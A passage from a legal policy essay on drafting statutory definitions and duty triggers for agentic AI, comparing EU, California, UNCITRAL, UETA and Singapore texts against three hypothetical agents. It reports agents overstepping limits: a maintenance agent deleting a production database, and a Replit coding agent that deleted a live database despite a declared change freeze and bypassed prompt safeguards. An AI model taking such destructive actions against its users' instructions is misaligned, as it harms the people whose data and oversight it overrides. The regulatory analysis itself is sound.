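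Ordinary rules work less well when they assume that each account belongs to a person. If an engineer lets the agent use her login and it deletes the database, the server's log will record the deletion under her name. She may have broken a rule against sharing credentials, but the company will struggle to tell her actions from the agent's. Similarly, if the hiring agent sends rejections from a manager's mailbox, applicants will reasonably think the manager wrote to them. Giving each agent its own account solves the attribution problem in the log, but the emails would still need to identify their sender.

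Access rules also don't distinguish sensible deletions from foolish ones. If the maintenance agent had permission to delete any large file on the server, it broke no access rule by deleting the production database, which it mistook for an old copy. To prevent this, the company would have to narrow the permission in advance or have somebody check the file before the runtime deletes it.

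## Which drafting choices bring agents within scope?

A lawmaker who wants a legal text to cover what agents do can change its threshold definition of AI or the conditions that trigger its duties. A regulator can also publish guidance without changing either. The wording in this table is simplified for comparison.

| Drafting choice | Typical words | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add "actions" to the list | "outputs such as predictions, content, decisions or actions" | Threshold definition |
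| Remove the list | "outputs that can influence an environment" | Threshold definition |
| Define AI by its actions | "a system that acts to achieve a goal" | Threshold definition |
| Define agents separately | "an AI system that can plan and carry out several steps" | Adds a second threshold |
| Put "action" in the trigger | "a decision or action about a person" | Duty trigger |
| Tie duties to access | "a system that can delete live records" | Duty trigger |
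| Issue guidance | None | Only how people read the text |

The hiring agent, the benefits agent and the maintenance agent can test each option.

### Adding "actions" to the list, or removing the list

The smallest amendment would insert "actions" after "decisions" in the usual list of outputs. ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard from two international standards bodies, comes close to this. ISO/IEC (2022) define an AI system by outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions", but their note on "prediction" mentions "additional outputs, such as recommendations, decisions and actions". Elsewhere they count creating a prediction as an action, so they apparently saw no firm line between outputs and actions.

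All three agents are already AI systems under a definition written around outputs, because their tool calls are outputs. Adding "actions" to the definition as a kind of output would not change whether they qualify, but it would affect later provisions that use the word "output". Under the EU AI Act, for example, a US employer's rejection of an applicant in Lyon would clearly be an output, though it would still be doubtful whether anyone had "used" it in the EU. If a law let people contest outputs, the benefits claimant could contest the closing of the file, and the retailer's customers could contest the deletion. Where the law imposed no duty on the retailer, adding "actions" would not create one.

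The main drawback of adding "actions" to a definition is its effect on laws that nobody amends. If one legislature writes "outputs or actions", a company in another state can argue that a law that says only "outputs" must cover less. A lawmaker can weaken that argument by stating that the new word only clarifies the old meaning.

California's 2024 definition refers to outputs that can influence an environment, without listing types of output. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defends this kind of drafting in *SB 1106* (2026), its analysis of a bill on agents. The committee argues that umbrella definitions should be simple and broad, because a legislature can narrow a broad term for one statute more easily than it can widen a narrow term that many statutes share. Eighteen months after it took effect, California's definition appeared in thirteen code sections.

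Removing the list doesn't change the threshold result for the three agents either, but anyone arguing that a closed file is itself an output could no longer rely on the word "decisions". The committee's language would make that argument even harder. The committee describes inputs and outputs as "anything a computer can process", such as numbers, text or video, which fits a tool call better than a missing database. It also writes that an agent can use "outputs, tools, and actions", as if these were three different things. A 2026 analysis of another bill is weak evidence of what the legislature meant in 2024, but a company's lawyers would probably quote it.

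### Defining a system by its actions

Electronic commerce lawyers have used action-based definitions for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, includes rules for contracts made by "electronic agents". The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 450.832* defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The West Virginia Legislature enacted the same words, and the federal definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7006*, is nearly identical. Under Tennessee's version, in Pocket Law's *Automated Transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

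The Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template for national laws, adopted in July 2024 by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL. It defines an "automated system" as a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a human (UNCITRAL, 2025). This definition starts with actions, whereas most AI laws start with outputs and leave readers to work out whether actions are included. The official guide to the Model Law explains that an output will ordinarily constitute an action. An action can also involve a physical change, as when software opens a valve on a pipeline.

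Both definitions cover all three agents, at least when they work unsupervised. But the laws would do almost nothing for the people the agents harmed, because both are about transactions. Neither closing a benefits file nor deleting a database forms or performs a contract. Rejecting a job applicant is closer, since UNCITRAL counts negotiation as part of forming a contract. Even there, the model law mainly stops a court from disregarding an action just because no human reviewed it, which doesn't help the applicant.

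A broad definition also does little harm here because the subject is narrow. UNCITRAL deliberately includes rule-based software that nobody would call intelligent. A digital thermostat could count as an automated system, but that has no legal effect unless it orders heating oil. An AI law that used the same definition to require risk assessments would burden everyone who owns a thermostat.

ISO/IEC 22989 has the same problem and a broader subject. It defines an "AI agent" as anything automated that senses and responds to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals. A thermostat senses the temperature and responds by turning on the heating. It may have no goals, but a legislature wouldn't want a statute's scope to depend on that. Vermont's action-based definition is similarly broad, while an earlier Texas text narrowed the same wording by also requiring the system to learn.

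### Why "infers" matters more than "actions"

Some automated systems act without anyone approving each step, yet few people would want an AI law to cover them. A backup script copies a company's files to another server at 2 a.m. every day, a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 19 degrees, and an office workflow closes any benefits file that is still missing a document after thirty days.

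| Definition | Backup script | Thermostat | Office workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Electronic agent" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UNCITRAL's "automated system" | Covered | Covered if it contains a computer | Covered |
| ISO/IEC's "AI agent" | Doubtful, because it hardly senses anything | Covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act, as it stands | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act with "actions" added | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

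Adding "actions" to the EU definition would not bring in machines that follow only rules written by people. The definition would still require a system to infer how to produce its results, and under the Act's recital 12 these machines don't infer anything.

Without the inference requirement, a definition that kept the word "outputs" would cover any machine that generates outputs that can influence an environment. The script generates copies, the thermostat generates a signal to the boiler, and the workflow generates an instruction to close a file, so all of them would be AI systems even though the definition didn't mention actions. The inference requirement is therefore the main reason simple automation is excluded, and a legislature that keeps it can add "actions" with little risk of covering such automation.

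A definition that relies on the word "infer" needs the right sense of it. ISO/IEC define inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, which can be rules or raw data. By that definition a thermostat infers. Its rule is to heat below 19 degrees, its data is a reading of 17, and its conclusion is to turn on the boiler. A careful drafter would therefore explicitly exclude systems that only follow rules set by people, as the EU did in a recital to its AI Act. A thermostat that learned a household's habits and set its own schedule might still be an AI system.

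The excluded office workflow closes the same files as the benefits agent would, and the claimant loses the same money. A legislature that wants to protect that claimant should use a law on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, rather than an AI statute. Such a law can cover both systems because it doesn't require inference.

### Defining agents separately

A legislature can also keep its definition of AI and add a separate one for agents. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, October 2025) named agentic AI as an emerging topic for state legislatures in 2026 and uncertainty about definitions as a persistent one. California's SB 1106, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, concerned both topics.

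The bill had less support than its voting record suggests. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records a 39–0 vote in the state Senate on 19 May 2026, when the bill was about companies that trade in personal data. An amendment in June added the definition of agentic AI, so the senators never voted on it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), an Assembly committee approved a revised version 12–0 on 1 July, and the Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August. The two-year session has since ended, so enacting the definition would require a new bill.

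The June version covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose results vary with chance. The AI also had to have all three of these capabilities: pursuing multistep or abstract objectives, carrying out actions or using tools, and getting outside its own network or shell (the program through which a computer takes direct commands). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that an agent with only two of these capabilities would fall outside the definition. It also objected that an enforcement agency would have to show how stochastic a system was before any duty applied. Under the three-capability requirement, the benefits agent wouldn't count as agentic AI if its only tool closed files on the office's own network, because it would never get outside that network.

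The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this definition "neither simple nor broad", and the author supplied another. In the July version, agentic AI can pursue goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them". It adjusts its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and it "can act in the world" in ways such as executing code and making purchases. The last example listed, "operating outside its own", is missing a noun.

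The maintenance agent fits the July version well, and so does a hiring agent that sends rejections unaided. The benefits agent fits the main sentence but might fall within an exception for a system that "only responds to direct prompts and instructions" and has neither shell access nor a way to send data out of its network. The office could argue that the agent only followed an instruction to clear a backlog. A court should probably reject this, because an agent that chooses its own steps does more than respond to instructions. But the exception seems aimed at chatbots, so its wording shouldn't leave room for the argument.

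The answer would have had little practical effect, because SB 1106 contained few duties. The state would have had to consider agents in a risk analysis for critical infrastructure and add its own agents to an inventory. If a state agency ran the benefits agent, the inventory would have had to include it, without anyone having to decide whether a tool call is a "simplified output". The private employer and the retailer would have had no new duties.

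The committee's analysis includes two alternative definitions. The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed one that requires "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would exclude the maintenance agent because it works alone. The committee suggested defining agentic AI as a system of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks and "select, direct, or execute actions", either "autonomously or semi-autonomously". This definition covers all three agents, including a supervised version of the hiring agent, but it doesn't define "agent".

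The Center for AI and Digital Policy said the bill would have been the first US law, federal or state, to define agentic AI. That may be true of the term "agentic AI", but "electronic agent" has been in US statutes for decades. Other bills have also mentioned agents, including Illinois HB 3021, which addressed commercial dealings in which a "chatbot or AI agent" may mislead a consumer. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists that bill as failed.

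### Does "minimal human intervention" exclude supervised agents?

*Mind the Gap* argues that nearly everyone who has tried to define agentic AI has made the same mistakes. The paper identifies four:

- describing software as if it had a mind
- confusing agentic AI with systems of several agents
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree
- mistaking stored text for learning

A single agent with permission to change a live database can do as much damage as a group, so the number of agents is a poor test of whether a law should cover a system. An agent that seems to learn is often a fixed model that other software supplies with text from earlier runs, so a definition that requires learning, like the earlier Texas one, may exclude many agents.

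UNCITRAL gives some support to the criticism of human vocabulary, since it avoids both "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody will think a system has a will of its own. But removing "decision" from laws that already use it would be risky, because the word gives claimants their best argument that agents are covered under the OECD's definition and many others, even if it suggests that machines have a will.

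The paper is less convincing about autonomy. It argues that an agent differs from a chatbot in kind, not level, because software runs the agent's model in a loop with tools. This fairly describes how developers build agents, but two agents with the same loop can differ greatly in how often a person checks them, and a law may reasonably take that into account.

*Mind the Gap* also proposes its own definition, built from the documentation of six developers. The definition describes an autonomous system that plans and carries out multi-step actions through tools "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". Suppose that a manager reads and approves each of the hiring agent's forty rejections. Forty approvals aren't minimal intervention, so the supervised agent would fall outside the definition. If the employer switched the approvals off, the agent would fall within it, even with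 the same model, tools and loop. An employer could also add a button that a manager clicks without reading and argue that humans intervene constantly. "Minimal" is itself a matter of degree, even though *Mind the Gap* objects to treating autonomy that way.

Two other phrases in the definition could exclude some agents. An agentic system must operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so an agent that ignored its instructions might no longer qualify, just when somebody wanted to apply the law to it. The system must also adapt "based on human feedback", but the maintenance agent adapts to what the server returns and may get no human feedback during a run. Both are sensible requirements, but they belong in the law's duties rather than its definition.

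UNCITRAL's definition handles supervision better because it refers to "necessary" review or intervention. The guide explains that this word keeps a system from falling outside the definition merely because a human oversees it. The test is whether the system can act without the review, so a hiring agent that could send its own emails remains an automated system when the employer chooses to check them. The "electronic agent" wording is weaker because it concerns how somebody uses the program. The federal version depends on whether an individual reviewed the action at the time, so an employer who did so might take the agent outside the definition.

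### Putting "action" in the duty trigger

If the threshold ignores supervision, the trigger can take account of it. Colorado's 2026 act also mentions an "action" in its trigger, as part of the definition of a consequential decision. This helps the benefits claimant, because closing a file is an action even if the office denies that the agent decided anything. The hiring agent's rejection email is an action too. The maintenance agent stays outside such a trigger if the action must be about a particular person, as it must in Colorado.

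A legal duty triggered by every action would be unworkable, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and most of them only open a file or look something up. The law therefore has to specify which actions trigger the duty. If it defines them by their effects, the owner may not know that the duty applied until the harm has happened.

That delay is acceptable when a rule only decides who bears a loss. UNCITRAL's model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. If an automated purchasing agent orders ten thousand chairs for an office of ten people, the order is attributed to the buyer. But under an optional article, the seller can't rely on the order if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have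 known, that the buyer didn't expect it. These rules apply regardless of whether the agent counts as AI or the order counts as an output. However, such rules wouldn't have protected the retailer's database.

### Tying duties to access and permissions

To prevent harm, a duty has to apply before the agent acts, when its capabilities are already known. Singapore has built guidance around this idea. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

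Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accepts in the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent", and lists common features instead. It separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act. A system that needs approval for every step can have a large action-space and little autonomy and still be an agent.

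IMDA's factors for judging possible harm include whether an agent can change data or only read it, whether it can access external systems, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Applying these factors to the three agents gives results that a definition of "output" can't.

| Agent | Access that matters | Can someone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Calendar and external email | Interview bookings easily, rejection emails less so |
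| Benefits | Permission to change claimants' records | The file can reopen, but a claimant may already have missed the rent |
| Maintenance | Permission to delete files on a live server | Only from a backup |

Dayos, one company in the framework, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases to live systems. Under a scheme like this, the maintenance agent probably couldn't have acted without restriction on a production server.

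A 2025 incident shows why an agent's permissions matter more than its instructions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Fortune report that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. Its user had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent was evidently still able to make them. The incident also undermines the claim in *Mind the Gap* that an agent's prompt strictly limits its behaviour. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system controls where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a safeguard in its prompt.

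The paper is right, however, that regulators should look at tool permissions and access controls. It criticises Singapore's 2020 framework for omitting them, but the 2026 version makes them central.

This approach is harder to use in a statute than in a voluntary framework. Permissions can change quickly, so a classification from last month may be wrong today. Some agents operate a computer through its screen and keyboard and can do nearly anything a person could do there, so a list of their permitted tools is uninformative. A law covering any software that can delete live records would also cover ordinary clean-up scripts. A legislature can avoid that by applying the access test only to software that meets the definition of AI.

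### Leaving the text alone

Many lawyers would rather not amend anything. Under the principle of technology neutrality, as UNCITRAL explains it, a law shouldn't require or favour a particular technology, so that it can also apply to technologies nobody has foreseen. UNCITRAL's model law therefore mentions neither "smart contracts" nor "artificial intelligence". The definition of "electronic agent" is good evidence for the principle, because it dates from 1999, long before language models could call tools, and still describes today's agents. By contrast, the word "stochastic" was dropped from California's bill after three weeks.

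A regulator can instead issue guidance on how an existing text applies, as the European Commission has done for the AI Act. It can confirm that all three agents are AI systems and that an unreviewed rejection is a decision, and it can revise the guidance quickly. But guidance doesn't bind a court and can't create a duty that the legislature left out, so the retailer with the maintenance agent would have the same few obligations as before.

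In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), a law review article, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley go further and argue that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI, because any definition will soon cover too much or too little. They say lawmakers should regulate conduct rather than things where possible. For example, a rule that nobody may end a person's benefits without giving reasons would cover the benefits agent, the office workflow and a human clerk. A rule that businesses must keep backups of customer records would have protected the retailer's customers better than any definition of AI.

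This argument is persuasive for harms that a person or a simple program could also cause, but less so for duties that make sense only for AI. A law can't require the hiring agent to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI unless it defines AI. Casey and Lemley accept that some laws must distinguish robots from people and prefer that courts do this case by case. If a definition is necessary, they would have regulators write a temporary one. But a company needs to know its duties before it is in court, which is why the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wants definitions that a business can apply without analysing a system's design.

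### A sample definition and a sample trigger

The two illustrative clauses below don't come from any statute. They use human supervision in the trigger but not in the threshold.

**Illustration of a threshold definition**

> "AI system" means a machine-based system that infers from its input what outputs to generate or what actions to take, whether directly or through other software. The term does not include a system that only applies rules that people have set in full. A system remains an AI system even if a person reviews or approves what it does.

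**Illustration of a duty trigger**

> The duties in this part apply to anyone who uses an AI system and gives it access that allows it, before a person has reviewed the particular action, to (a) refuse or end a person's employment, housing, credit or public benefits; or (b) delete or change records, or move money, if this could seriously harm others and nobody could readily reverse it. A person reviews an action only if they examine the reasons for it and have authority to stop it.

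The duties could include limiting the agent's access to what its task requires and recording what it did.

| System | AI system? | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | Yes | Yes, under (a), unless a manager properly reviews each rejection |
| Benefits agent | Yes | Yes, under (a) |
| Maintenance agent | Yes | Yes, under (b), unless the retailer could readily restore the database |
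| Office workflow | No | No |

Because the trigger depends on access, the duties would apply to the retailer from the day it connected the maintenance agent to the live server. It could avoid them by keeping a working backup or by removing the agent's permission to delete live files, and either step would have protected the customers. An employer couldn't avoid them by having a manager click "approve" without reading what was being approved.

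The clauses have gaps, and lawyers would argue about what "seriously" and "readily" mean. An agent that operates a whole computer would nearly always meet the trigger, even if its owner wanted it only to fill in forms. If an agent broke into another organisation's database, the trigger might not apply, because nobody gave the agent that access.

The office workflow also remains out of scope, although it can stop the same payments as the benefits agent. A legislature could cover it by making paragraph (a) apply to any automated system when public benefits are at stake. The duties would then apply to every benefits office whose software closes files automatically, including offices that have never used AI.
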